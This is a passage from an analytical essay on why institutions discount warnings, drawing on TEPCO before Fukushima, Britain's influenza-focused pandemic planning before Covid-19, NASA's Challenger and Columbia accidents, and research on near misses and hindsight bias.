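The High Court found Muto's referral reasonable because the evaluation was six years old, experts disagreed about it, the calculated height seemed strange to people throughout the company, and TEPCO needed to know how high a wall to build. The 2022 judges called the same decision extremely irrational because it delayed any defences. Both courts treated the referral as a single choice, but it had two parts. Muto asked for a study, and TEPCO built no defences against large tsunamis while it waited. Asking for the study is much easier to justify than building nothing in the meantime.

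A study can fulfil a duty to inquire if its result could change what the institution does. Kaneto did not expect the society to dismiss the tsunami, and Sakai's phrase "buying time" suggests that he did not either. If they were right, the study could still have determined the size of the wall, but it was unlikely to show that TEPCO needed no defences. The company could therefore have started on the defences it would need at any plausible tsunami height, such as protection for the emergency power supply.

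The paper the engineers showed other operators after the July meeting proposed revising the society's method in about three years and carrying out whatever measures were possible in the meantime. That would have been a good answer to a disputed warning. But when the tsunami came, TEPCO had done nothing to protect the plant against water above 10 metres. TEPCO had set up the cross-departmental group two years after Muto's referral, only seven months before the disaster, and the group met several times in those months.

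It also matters who does the study. Of the 29 members of the committee that produced the society's 2002 method, 9 were academics. The others worked for power companies, their affiliates and contractors, or the electricity industry's research institute. The High Court saw no evidence of bias in the committee's work, and American regulators ranked the method among the most advanced in the world. Still, the evaluation had challenged the society's own assumption, and TEPCO was asking the society to judge that challenge. A panel without ties to the industry would have given a more convincing answer, whatever it concluded. Judges may defer to expert review in any case. When shareholders tried to stop another utility from restarting its reactors, a district court said that directors would not normally breach their duty if experts had examined safety first (Japan Today's *Court rejects shareholders'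 bid to halt planned restart of Shika reactors*).

An institution that commissions a study of a warning should also report the warning to those who could act before the study is finished. In the final criminal appeal, Justice Kusano agreed with the acquittals. But according to Maeda, he also believed that the executives had a duty to report the 2008 calculation promptly to the state, and that prosecutors might have been able to bring a negligence case over their failure to do so. Reporting it would have cost TEPCO far less than a sea wall, and the regulator could then have decided whether the plant should keep running while the society studied the evaluation.

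## How specific a warning must be: Britain before Covid-19

Few warnings are as exact as the one TEPCO's managers received, a calculation of the water's height in metres at their own plant. After a disaster, an institution can often argue that the warnings it received were too general to act on or concerned a different event. British officials could make both arguments after Covid-19, because they had spent about fifteen years preparing for an influenza pandemic and a coronavirus arrived instead. In *Module 1 report*, the first report of the official UK Covid-19 Inquiry, Hallett (2024) concluded that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic".

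### One scenario for every pandemic

From 2005 until just before Covid-19, the government's risk assessments described pandemic influenza as the most significant civil emergency facing the country. When Matt Hancock became health secretary in July 2018, a briefing note for him put the annual chance of a pandemic at 3 per cent, because there had been three in the twentieth century. It put the deaths in a "reasonable worst case scenario" at 750,000.

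A reasonable worst-case scenario is a challenging but plausible version of a risk, which planners use to work out what a response would need. The Civil Contingencies Secretariat, a unit of the Cabinet Office, grouped similar risks together and chose one such scenario to represent each group. It had two for infectious diseases:

| Risk assessment | Influenza pandemic | Other emerging infectious disease |
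|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 deaths; half the population ill | 200 deaths; 2,000 ill |
| 2016 | 750,000 deaths; half the population ill | 101 to 1,000 deaths; 2,000 to 10,000 ill |
| 2019 | 820,000 deaths; half the population ill | 200 deaths; 2,000 ill |

Officials based the smaller scenario on SARS, a coronavirus that infected about 8,000 people worldwide in 2002–03 and killed 774. Their expert advisers had called a similar outbreak likely, but added in 2013 that they could not estimate its likelihood or impact beyond that. The health department still used SARS as its only model. In the 2019 scenario, officials also assumed that basic contact tracing would control the outbreak.

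No scenario covered a pandemic of a new disease other than influenza. Covid-19 was such a disease, and by June 2023 official figures showed more than 225,000 British deaths involving it. Officials had omitted this kind of pandemic because they assumed that the influenza scenario represented all pandemics well enough, not because they thought it too unlikely. They summed up their assumption as "ready for flu, ready for anything". The government's only pandemic strategy, published in 2011 and never updated, likewise stated that planners could adapt it to a disease such as SARS.

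Even the people in charge could overlook how narrow the plan was. David Cameron, prime minister from 2010 to 2016, wrote in his evidence that the government had treated a pandemic as one of its highest risks. Counsel points out in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 1 Public Hearing on 19 June 2023* (2023) that the risk was specifically an influenza pandemic, and Cameron agrees.

### What scientists had said about coronaviruses

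In 2003 Philip Mortimer, a former head of virology at the Public Health Laboratory Service, warned against assuming that SARS was unlikely to recur or that another outbreak would be controllable. He advised the country to build up local laboratories, contact tracers and isolation beds. MERS, a deadlier coronavirus, appeared in 2012 and caused a major outbreak in South Korean hospitals in 2015. The World Health Organization put both on its 2017 list of viruses that urgently needed research. A year later it added "Disease X", a placeholder for an unknown pathogen that might cause the next pandemic.

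Mortimer's warning was fairly specific, since he named a disease and the measures he wanted. "Disease X" was about as general as a warning can be, with no information about how the disease would spread, how many people it would kill or which drugs might work.

Hallett found that SARS and MERS had made another coronavirus outbreak foreseeable, even on the scale of a pandemic. She wrote that Covid-19 "was not a black swan event", rejecting what several witnesses and government departments had told the Inquiry, that it was too far outside experience for anyone to have foreseen. She called the absence of such a scenario from the risk assessments a "fundamental error" by the health department and the Civil Contingencies Secretariat.

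The record supports her on foreseeability. SARS killed about 10 per cent of those known to have caught it and MERS about 35 per cent, while other coronaviruses spread easily but cause only colds. It was not hard to imagine a coronavirus that was both dangerous and easy to catch. Before September 2001, American officials had similarly imagined hijacked aircraft killing some people and exotic weapons killing many, but had not connected the two ideas.

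### Exercises Alice and Cygnus

The government ran two relevant exercises in 2016. In February, Exercise Alice simulated an outbreak of MERS in England, after the chief medical officer had raised concerns about how the country would cope. The scenario began with three patients and grew to 50 confirmed cases with up to 650 contacts. Participants asked how South Korea had managed its own MERS outbreak, when it quarantined about 17,000 people, and discussed isolating patients' contacts at home or in hotels.

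Exercise Alice produced 12 actions. They included developing a MERS test with a plan for expanding testing capacity, writing a briefing paper on South Korea, and comparing the costs and benefits of quarantine and self-isolation. The Department of Health was supposed to assign the actions to people but never did. Its most senior official, Sir Christopher Wormald, told the Inquiry that his staff had partly carried out some of the actions. Nobody completed the paper on South Korea or the work on quarantine.

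Exercise Cygnus followed in October. Over three days, more than 950 people rehearsed the response to the seventh week of an influenza pandemic that had infected up to half the population. The exercise report, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), described the country's emergency command structures as "a sound basis" for a response. But it found that plans, policies and capability were "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". Hospitals, social care and the services that handle the dead lacked the capacity to expand. Because the scenario began in the seventh week, participants could not practise stopping the virus early.

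In February 2017, a committee of ministers that included the prime minister, Theresa May, agreed that the government should plan for pandemics with different characteristics. It also agreed to consider encouraging people outside essential services to stay at home, along with more radical ways of controlling transmission. All of this would have been useful against a coronavirus. Two months later, officials left all of it out of the work plan for the Pandemic Flu Readiness Board, the group responsible for following up Cygnus. The board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, while the government was moving staff to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal.

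Cygnus had produced 22 recommendations. An internal progress report that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry also released shows that by June 2020 the government had completed 8 of them, partly addressed 6, and was still working on the other 8. The Department of Health and Social Care told the public in its *Annex A about Exercise Cygnus* that it had taken forward actions on all 22. Both accounts can be true, because taking an action forward does not mean finishing it. Officials also marked two recommendations about overwhelmed hospitals "complete" after writing internal briefing papers, even though NHS England was still drafting the guidance that staff would need.

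### How the scenario limited what officials noticed

The government had thought thoroughly about one scenario, an influenza pandemic, and that scenario shaped the questions it asked. Wendy Barclay, a virologist on the committee that advised on new respiratory viruses, told the Inquiry that ministers and officials had filled the committee's agendas with set tasks. Its members therefore had no time to consider the unexpected. The chair of the vaccines committee could not recall the department asking about any pandemic other than influenza. At Public Health England, the agency responsible for controlling outbreaks, "large scale" meant a few hundred cases of a dangerous new disease.

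Dame Deirdre Hine's review of the 2009 swine flu pandemic had identified part of the problem. She worried that people might mistake a reasonable worst-case scenario for a prediction. Officials who make that mistake have little reason to commission advice on anything else, and without that advice they are unlikely to discover that the scenario is too narrow.

The risk assessments made this worse by repeatedly stating, between 2008 and 2019, that the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS. Hallett asked the government for the plan, never received one, and was not satisfied that it had ever existed. An official who worried about coronaviruses could have read those assessments and concluded that somebody else had dealt with the problem.

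All three failures occurred. In their risk assessments, officials failed to imagine a coronavirus pandemic, although scientists outside the process had conceived of one. They failed to credit their advisers' caveat about how little anyone knew beyond SARS. They also failed to act after Exercises Alice and Cygnus, accepting the findings but leaving most of the work unfinished. The failure to imagine is less excusable than usual here because officials had limited their own view by letting one scenario represent every pandemic.

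### The officials' defence

Katharine Hammond, who ran the Civil Contingencies Secretariat from 2016 to 2020, told the Inquiry that nobody could reasonably anticipate and plan for everything. The system was meant to identify the capabilities the country needed and adapt them quickly when something happened. She thought that working on several pandemic scenarios would have taken too many resources and that her staff did not realistically have the capacity.

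Much of this is reasonable. Experts across the Western world regarded influenza as the greatest pandemic threat, and Hallett accepts that it still is. She agrees with two expert witnesses that nobody could have expected the country to be fully prepared for an outbreak of an unknown pathogen on this scale. False alarms also do harm, and she wants governments to avoid both complacency and overreaction.

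But the likelihood of influenza explains only why officials planned for it first. They could have closed the gap without planning for everything, by adding a larger version of their existing scenario for emerging diseases. The extra work would have cost little compared with the risk. Suppose the chance of a pandemic other than influenza was 1 in 200 a year, a sixth of the official figure for influenza. If it cost the government as much as Covid-19, which is expected to cost more than £376 billion, the expected cost would be about £1.9 billion a year, before counting any deaths. Planning that reduced this by 1 per cent would be worth about £19 million a year. Nobody in 2016 knew that the bill would be so large, partly because the Treasury had not considered a long lockdown, but officials did know that a pandemic could kill hundreds of thousands of people.

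Hammond's point about adapting capabilities is the best part of the defence, but it conflicts with the claim that Covid-19 was a different event. Either the influenza plan was supposed to work for other respiratory viruses, in which case the arrival of one does not excuse its failure, or officials needed another plan. The government largely abandoned the 2011 strategy when Covid-19 arrived.

Hancock argued that preparing for influenza was a smaller mistake than the "flawed doctrine" of dealing with a pandemic's effects instead of preventing them. The 2011 strategy was a plan for coping with 210,000 to 315,000 additional deaths in as little as 15 weeks, based on the assumption that nobody could stop a new virus from spreading. Sir Christopher Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, "half" agreed, but thought it sensible to have a plan for when all else fails. Hancock had an interest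 in blaming a doctrine he had inherited, and had himself been responsible for the strategy for about 18 months before the pandemic. Still, if he is right, the government would have been badly prepared for influenza too, and a more specific warning would not have helped much.

### The boy and the paraffin lamp

Courts have had to decide how closely a disaster must match what someone should have foreseen. On 8 November 1958, Post Office workmen in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended while they took a tea break, with a tent over it and lighted paraffin lamps nearby. An eight-year-old boy and his ten-year-old uncle went exploring with one of the lamps. The younger boy knocked it into the hole, and the paraffin vapour exploded. The flame rose about 30 feet, and he fell into the hole and was severely burned.

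The Scottish courts rejected his claim because nobody could have foreseen an explosion. *Remoteness of Damages* recounts that the Post Office's side conceded that minor burns might have been foreseeable but argued that a thirty-foot flame was different in kind. The House of Lords found for the boy in *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963). Lord Jenkins thought the distinction between burning and explosion "too fine to warrant acceptance". Lord Reid accepted that the explosion was unforeseeable but said that burns from a lamp were foreseeable. He held that a careless defender escapes liability only if the damage differs in kind from what was foreseeable. The defender is still liable if the damage was worse than expected or if a known source of danger caused it in an unexpected way.

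By analogy, influenza and Covid-19 caused the same kind of harm, since in each case a respiratory virus made huge numbers of people ill at once and put hospitals under extreme strain. The analogy is limited because the workmen were plainly careless, and the rule determines only which injuries a careless party must pay for, not which precautions a government owes its citizens. The judges also had no formula for how broadly to describe a harm, so the Scottish courts could call the same accident an explosion and reach the opposite result.

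The decision in *Hughes* is fair if harms count as the same kind when they require the same precautions, as with the hijackings of September 11 and the tsunami at Fukushima. A workman left to guard the tent would have prevented both an ordinary burn and an explosion. Britain needed spare hospital capacity, stronger social care and protective equipment for either an influenza or a coronavirus pandemic, so the "different event" defence fails for those measures. The defence is stronger for mass testing and contact tracing, which the influenza strategy did not call for. But both had come up in Exercise Alice, and officials never asked what would happen if the outbreak in that exercise grew to the size of the one in Exercise Cygnus.

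### What a general warning can require

A warning such as "Disease X" slightly raises the estimated probability of many different events, so it mainly supports precautions that would help in most of them. Suppose five kinds of pandemic each have a 0.5 per cent chance of happening in a given year, and each would cost £100 billion. The total expected loss is £2.5 billion a year. A laboratory network that reduced the loss from all five by 2 per cent would be worth £50 million a year. A drug that reduced the loss from only one of them by 5 per cent would be worth £25 million a year, half as much as the network, even though it does more against the disease it treats.

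Some of Britain's influenza planning was useful in this way. The draft law that officials wrote after Cygnus became the initial basis of the Coronavirus Act 2020. Officials also activated a prearranged research contract to study how the public was responding to official messages. Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, told the Inquiry that nobody could have a specific response ready for every eventuality, but that "there are generic capabilities which are important across the piece". The capabilities Hallett lists are testing and contact tracing that the government can expand quickly, a workable isolation system, border health controls, spare capacity in health and social care, stocks of protective equipment, and protection for vulnerable people.

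Other measures need specific information. Scientists cannot make a diagnostic test or a vaccine for a virus they have not identified. Britain had chosen its stockpiled antiviral drugs for influenza, and the right length of quarantine depends on when infected people become infectious. Closing borders or schools does great harm and may be useless against the disease that arrives, so a general warning cannot justify it. Such a warning is still enough reason to decide beforehand who may order these measures and on what evidence, which takes few resources. Britain had not done this for lockdowns. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist, told the Inquiry that there were no guidelines for when to impose one and no clear expectations of what it would achieve.

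By January 2020, South Korea had better capabilities than Britain, including a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing rapidly. It had built them after its own MERS outbreak. Britain had seen only one confirmed case of SARS, which helps to explain why its officials felt less need to prepare, but the participants in Exercise Alice had asked for South Korea's experience with MERS to be studied.

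An institution that relies on general capabilities should test them on an event its plans were not written for. Officials could have repeated Cygnus with a coronavirus scenario to check whether being ready for influenza meant being ready for anything. Before Covid-19, none of the United Kingdom's four nations held an exercise for an epidemic or pandemic of an emerging disease.

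## Why institutions discount warnings they have received

Unlike the British officials, who could argue that most of their warnings had concerned a different disease, NASA's managers had been warned about the faults that destroyed the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. Both faults had appeared on earlier flights, and engineers and managers had discussed them in formal reviews. The inquiries into the two losses show in unusual detail how an institution can receive a warning repeatedly and still give it less and less weight.

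### How a fault became normal

Thiokol built the shuttle's booster rockets in segments and sealed each joint with two rubber O-rings, the second as a backup for the first. Its designers did not expect hot gas to touch either ring. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, a 1977 test showed that the joint opened slightly under pressure when it should have closed. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, reported that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. He then wrote two memos for his branch chief to sign. The first warned of "hot gas leaks and resulting catastrophic failure". The commissioners found no reply to either memo.

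Erosion of the rings began on the shuttle's second flight. The table gives its depth in thousandths of an inch.

| Flight | What engineers found | What managers did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | A primary ring eroded by 53 | Did not raise it at the next flight's readiness review |
| February 1984 | Erosion in two joints | Accepted it, because they expected no more than 90, and a ring with 95 missing had sealed in a laboratory |
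| January 1985 | Soot behind primary rings after the coldest launch so far | Called it "not desirable but is acceptable" |
| April 1985 | A primary ring that eroded by 171 and never sealed, and a backup ring that eroded by 32 | Imposed a launch constraint, then waived it for six flights in a row |

A launch constraint formally barred flying until somebody had resolved the problem or explained why it would not recur. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, imposed this constraint and also waived it.

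The sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that technical experts "defined risk away" in the years before both accidents. She calls this the normalization of deviance, which *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* explains as the gradual redefinition of something deviant as normal. In rough outline, NASA engineers found damage that the design did not allow for, studied it and explained why the shuttle could tolerate it. They then used that explanation to set a new limit, and judged the next damage against it instead of the original design. Any erosion was a surprise in 1981, but by 1984 managers were asking only whether it would stay below 95 thousandths of an inch, when their own worst prediction was 90.

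In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, Feynman criticized one of these reasons, that the damage had stopped short of causing a failure. Officials had claimed a safety factor of three because gas had eroded an O-ring to only a third of the depth at which it would fail. Feynman replied that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, because its designers did not mean the beam to crack.

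### Counting lucky flights as safe ones

NASA managers estimated the chance of a shuttle disaster at 1 in 100,000, while engineers estimated it at 1 in 100. Feynman pointed out that, if the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Of nearly 2,900 earlier solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. He thought special care might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials answered that, because the shuttle carried people, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

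Some engineers' estimates were closer to the managers' than others. For the shuttle's main engines alone, the manufacturer's engineers estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure, Marshall's engineers 1 in 300, and an independent consultant 1 or 2 in 100. But even the lowest of these estimates was ten times the 1 in 100,000 that NASA's managers gave.

Feynman compared the use of past flights as proof of safety to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. A safe landing is some evidence that a shuttle is safe, but how much depends on what else happened during the flight. Suppose, as an invented example, that engineers think there is a 10 per cent chance that a joint is dangerous. A dangerous joint destroys the shuttle on 5 per cent of flights, erodes without destroying it on 45 per cent and shows no damage on 50 per cent. A sound joint erodes on 2 per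 cent of flights and never fails. The shuttle then lands safely.

| What people record about the flight | Chance that the joint is dangerous |
|---|---|
| Safe landing, no damage | 5% |
| Safe landing, eroded ring | 71% |
| Safe landing, condition of the ring not recorded | 9.5% |

An engineer who has seen the shuttle's eroded O-ring should be alarmed, while a manager who knows only that the shuttle landed has reason to feel very slightly reassured. Both are reasoning correctly from what they know. A near miss, an event that could have been a disaster but was not, is therefore a warning only to people who record it as something other than a success.

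In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested how people treat near misses. They gave students and NASA staff an account of a manager who made questionable decisions before the launch of an unmanned spacecraft, and varied how the mission ended. Participants who read that luck had averted a disaster judged the manager about as favorably as those who read that the mission had simply succeeded, and more favorably than those who read that it had failed. In a second experiment, participants decided whether to keep driving a Mars rover when a dust storm might be coming. All of them had the same forecast, but those who knew that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed were more willing to drive.

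People judging a written scenario have no careers or crews to worry about, so these experiments cannot show how strong the effect was at NASA. They do suggest that the effect can occur without schedule pressure. In later work on hurricanes, Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin found that near misses could also make people more cautious if the account emphasized how close the harm had come. The way an institution describes a near miss may therefore matter as much as whether it reports it.

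### How the warning shrank on its way up

NASA reviewed each flight in stages, from the contractor through Marshall and the shuttle programme's manager in Houston to headquarters in Washington. In February 1985 Thiokol gave Marshall an 18-page analysis of the damage from the coldest launch, which noted that low temperatures made leaks more likely. When the analysis reached the headquarters review nine days later, it was a one-page chart that described the risk as acceptable and did not mention temperature.

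Other warnings disappeared because of how people classified them. The programme manager, Arnold Aldrich, testified that the booster project did not count O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so it filed no anomaly reports, which would have reached him. He and Jesse Moore, the head of space flight at headquarters, did not know about the launch constraint or the waivers. In December 1985 a Thiokol manager proposed closing the erosion problem, which nobody had fixed. When the commissioners asked why, he said, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's tracking system listed the problem as closed on 23 January 1986, five days before Challenger's last flight. Mulloy testified that this entry was an error.

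Vaughan calls this kind of loss "structural secrecy". It can happen without anyone hiding anything, because people who summarise a long document for busy superiors leave out whatever they consider settled. If each of three levels passes on four concerns out of five, only about half will reach the top.

The British sociologist Barry Turner described something similar in the 1970s, after studying official reports on disasters such as the 1966 collapse of a colliery tip onto a school at Aberfan in Wales. He argued that a disaster has an incubation period, during which events that conflict with an organisation's beliefs about danger accumulate but nobody connects them. Different departments hold different pieces of information, and people concentrate on a more familiar hazard or dismiss complaints from outsiders as uninformed. Vaughan notes that a long incubation period also gives an organisation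 more chances to intervene. At NASA, the incubation period lasted more than eight years from Ray's first report.

Headquarters had at least some warning. In August 1985, Thiokol and Marshall briefed officials there in detail on every known case of erosion. The briefing described the lack of a good backup seal in the joints between segments as "most critical" but concluded that it was safe to keep flying. The Presidential Commission found that the history in the briefing was detailed enough to require corrective action before the next flight.

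### The engineers who had to prove the danger

By then some of Thiokol's engineers no longer accepted the official position. On 31 July 1985 Roger Boisjoly wrote to Robert Lund, the company's vice president for engineering, that if the April failure recurred in a joint between segments, it would be "a jump ball" whether that joint held, and the result could be a catastrophe and the loss of human life. Boisjoly asked for a dedicated team, and Lund announced one three weeks later. But on 1 October another engineer, Robert Ebeling, began a report on the team's progress with "HELP!" and complained of constant delays.

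On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected freezing temperatures for Challenger's launch the next morning. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed two conference calls held that evening. In the first, Thiokol's staff thought the launch should wait until noon or the afternoon. In the second, Lund recommended not launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the O-rings on the coldest earlier flight. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" but added that he would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Mulloy argued that the data did not support the recommendation.

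Thiokol's staff then left the call to confer privately. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, repeated their objections until they saw that they were not persuading the managers. Jerry Mason, the most senior manager present, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision without polling the engineers, and the company returned to the call and recommended launching. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight the next morning, killing all seven people on board.

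Lund later explained that Thiokol normally had to convince Marshall that it was ready to fly. That evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and he did not notice the switch until days later. The switch decided the outcome because the evidence about the seals was inconclusive. Under the usual rule, that doubt would have kept the shuttle on the ground.

The engineers' case had a weakness. Someone on the call pointed out that soot had also leaked past a ring at 75°F (24°C), and Boisjoly admitted that he could not quantify his concern. But the managers compared only flights with damaged rings, which showed no clear pattern with temperature. All four flights at 63°F (17°C) or below had ring damage, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F (19°C) or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be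 about 1 in 300. Neither Thiokol's engineers nor NASA made this comparison, though the engineers could have.

The two sides also had different precautions in mind. Waiting until the afternoon would have been a small burden. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), a White House committee estimated that recovering from the Challenger disaster cost $12 billion. At that figure, each extra percentage point of risk had an expected cost of $120 million, before counting the lives of the crew. A permanent rule against launching below 53°F was a much larger demand. Mulloy said his reported remark about waiting until "next April" was a complaint about such a rule. He could have delayed one launch and argued about the rule afterwards.

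### Did managers gamble with lives?

The simplest account of Challenger is that managers knew the launch might kill the crew and went ahead to protect the schedule and the contract. Some evidence supports this. The commissioners concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their position "in order to accommodate a major customer". In March 1983, less than a week before a launch, NASA had waived its requirement that the joint be able to survive a failure. Two officials said the purpose was to let that flight go ahead, though the official who signed the waiver denied it.

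Vaughan's account fits more of the evidence. The same official said that everyone in the programme had considered the boosters one of its least worrying parts. Boisjoly himself had been comfortable with continued flights at normal temperatures, because tests suggested that the backup ring would seal in the first moments after ignition. Thiokol's engineers had helped write the justifications for flying. Managers who knew they were gambling would also have had little reason to spend two hours arguing over about 14 technical charts, or to ask for the final recommendation in writing.

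Normalization explains less about the last six months. Boisjoly had stated plainly in his memo what could happen, and Ebeling had told colleagues that Thiokol should stop shipping motors. Schedule pressure probably also contributed, by giving managers a reason to prefer the reassuring interpretation that years of accepted erosion had supplied. In the terms used for September 11 and Fukushima, this was mostly a failure to credit the warning, though those who had accepted it by 1985 failed to act. *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, reports the Presidential Commission's conclusion that managers "had known (or should have known)" the joints were hazardous. The evidence that they should have known is stronger than the evidence that they did.

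### Columbia and the foam

NASA's original specification forbade the shuttle's external fuel tank to shed debris that could endanger the crew, but pieces of its insulating foam broke off on most flights. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that, as shuttles kept landing safely, engineers and managers came to treat foam strikes as a maintenance problem. They called the strikes "in-family", meaning within their experience, or an "accepted risk".

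NASA had also had a near miss. In December 1988, debris from a booster gouged the shuttle Atlantis in 707 places and knocked off a heat-resistant tile. A thick aluminium plate happened to be underneath, and the mission's commander believed that without it the heat of re-entry might have burned through the shuttle's skin. Engineers changed the booster's coating and closed the matter.

In October 2002 a large piece of foam came off a ramp near the front of the tank and dented a booster. Managers declined to classify this as an anomaly, although they had classified every earlier loss they had noticed from that spot as one. They asked for an explanation, then let the deadline slip until after two more missions. Meanwhile, NASA's safety office estimated a 99 per cent chance that foam would not come off there again. The board later counted seven losses in 72 flights with usable images, or about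 10 per cent, including one on Columbia's last flight and two that NASA had missed. The four losses known at the time, in 71 flights, give a rate of nearly 6 per cent, or about an 11 per cent chance of at least one loss over two missions.

Columbia was the second of those missions. The day after its launch on 16 January 2003, analysts saw on film that a large piece of foam had hit the left wing. They could not see the damage, so they asked for pictures of the shuttle in orbit, but managers ultimately declined to seek any. The board counted three requests for images and at least eight other missed opportunities to discover the damage. Columbia broke up as it re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, killing its seven crew members.

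Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, said she never received a formal request, according to Spaceflight Now's *Ham overcome by emotion when describing anguish* (2003). Spaceflight Now also reported that transcripts of her team's meetings contain no discussion of the requests. But The New York Times (2003) reported that NASA officially withdrew one informal request and that an official at headquarters turned down an offer of help from an Air Force surveillance agency. These accounts can all be true, because engineers asked through people they knew and nobody asked the team that could have settled the question. Ham's account may reduce her blame, but it does not show that NASA never received the requests.

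Without pictures, the engineers relied on a computer model called Crater. Engineers had tested it on debris of up to 3 cubic inches, but the foam was about 1,200 cubic inches. They concluded that the worst threat was local damage to the tiles, and the management team accepted this after only a few questions. Yet Ham had doubts about the earlier reasoning, and six days after the launch she wrote in an email that the briefing on October's foam loss "was not good."

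Managers also assumed that nothing could be done for the crew even if the wing was damaged. This assumption removes the main reason to inquire, so people who hold it may never discover that it is false. The board worked out a rescue and a repair that might have brought the crew home, but both required someone to inspect the wing first.

### Blame when nobody sees a violation

Normalization reduces the blame that individuals deserve, because people who honestly believe a risk is acceptable have not chosen to endanger anyone. It reduces the institution's blame less, because an institution can assign someone to track how far it has drifted from its own requirements. NASA had written down that hot gas should not reach the O-rings and that the tank should not shed dangerous debris, so it could have compared every flight with those requirements. Its staff saw each departure from them and recorded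 their reasons for allowing it, but apparently did not notice how far the departures had taken them in total.

When information is lost between levels, blame shifts from those at the top to whoever kept it from them. On the eve of Challenger's launch, Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, decided not to tell Aldrich about Thiokol's objections. He and Mulloy telephoned Aldrich around midnight to discuss the ships that were to recover the boosters, but did not mention the objections. Challenger's launch director testified that he would not have launched had he known of them. On List's account of group responsibility, however, NASA still had reasonable access to the information, because Reinartz or Mulloy could easily have passed it on during that call.

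Lund was responsible for engineering, so he deserves some blame for accepting an unreasonable standard of proof. The managers at Marshall who pressed it on him deserve more, because his company, a contractor, depended on them for business. An institution can guard against this by stating in advance who must prove what, so that people don't have to spot a shift in the burden of proof during a late-night discussion.

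An organisation and the people in it can both be to blame, which answers the objection that blaming the organisation excuses everyone in it. Reinartz can be responsible for his decision about a telephone call, and NASA for a system that left the decision to him. The Columbia board saw the opposite danger, that if an inquiry stops at individual mistakes, people will replace a manager and think the problem is solved. It held that NASA's culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam did.

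NASA's share of the blame was greater in 2003 than in 1986. After Challenger it had reorganised and set up a new safety office, but did not give that office the direct authority the Presidential Commission had recommended. The board found that by the eve of Columbia's loss, weak concern about unexpected results, a silent safety programme and schedule pressure had all returned. As after the loss of the Titanic, the first disaster raised the standard for judging the next. NASA's managers could say in 1986 that they had not understood how a known fault comes to seem normal, but by 2003 an official inquiry had explained it to them. The board did not blame NASA alone. The shuttle programme had lost 40 per cent of its purchasing power in a decade, and the board doubted that Congress and the White House had provided the money needed to fly safely.

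## False alarms, hindsight and the case against blame

People blamed for ignoring a warning can fairly point out that their critics know how things turned out. For example, the investigators who counted NASA's missed opportunities to discover the damage to Columbia's wing knew that the wing was damaged, but the managers who missed those opportunities did not. Those blamed can add that inquiries seldom look at warnings that came to nothing, and that acting on a warning can also do harm.

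### Pearl Harbor and the noise

Japan's attack on the American fleet at Pearl Harbor in December 1941 is the classic case for this defence. The historian Roberta Wohlstetter began studying it in the mid-1950s, working largely from 39 volumes of congressional hearings, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Roberta Wohlstetter, 94; wrote Pearl Harbor study*. She concluded that the United States had never had such complete intelligence about an enemy, yet the attack surprised it.

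Roberta Wohlstetter argued that the United States failed to anticipate the attack on Pearl Harbor because the true reports lay among many false and irrelevant ones, which she called "noise". Some intelligence pointed to Pearl Harbor, but History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter* notes that other reports pointed to Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines. Earlier false alarms had made the country less alert. American planners also found it hard to believe that Japan would start a war it could not hope to win. Wohlstetter wrote that a signal is "always crystal clear" after the event, but beforehand it is "obscure and pregnant with conflicting meanings".

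This is a good defence for an officer accused of missing an obvious clue, but a weaker one for the institution. Wohlstetter also found that rivalry between the army and the navy hindered communication, and that nobody collected and relayed intelligence centrally. Those faults made the noise worse, and the government could have corrected them without knowing where Japan would strike. She thought plans had to work without certainty. For example, a commander who cannot tell which of four targets an enemy will choose has some reason to guard all four.

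### Experiments on hindsight

Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an event as more predictable after learning that it happened. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff devised experiments to measure it, and writes in *Hindsight bias* that Wohlstetter's book strongly influenced him. In his 1975 paper, reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), students read a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. Four other groups read the same account with a final sentence stating which outcome had occurred. Each group was given a different outcome, so three of them read something false.

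Students who did not know the outcome gave a British victory a 33.8 per cent chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57.2 per cent. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, and in every one students gave an outcome a higher probability if they had been told it happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Students who thought the British had won also gave more weight than those who thought the Gurkhas had won to the fact that British officers had learned caution after sharp reverses. This is close to what Wohlstetter had described, since the facts were the same and only some readers saw them as signals.

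In a second experiment Fischhoff told students the outcome but asked them to answer as if they did not know it. The rise was still 9.2 points. When a third group had to guess the answers of other students who did not know the outcome, the rise was 8.7 points. Members of an inquiry have much the same task as this group when they ask what officials should have expected.

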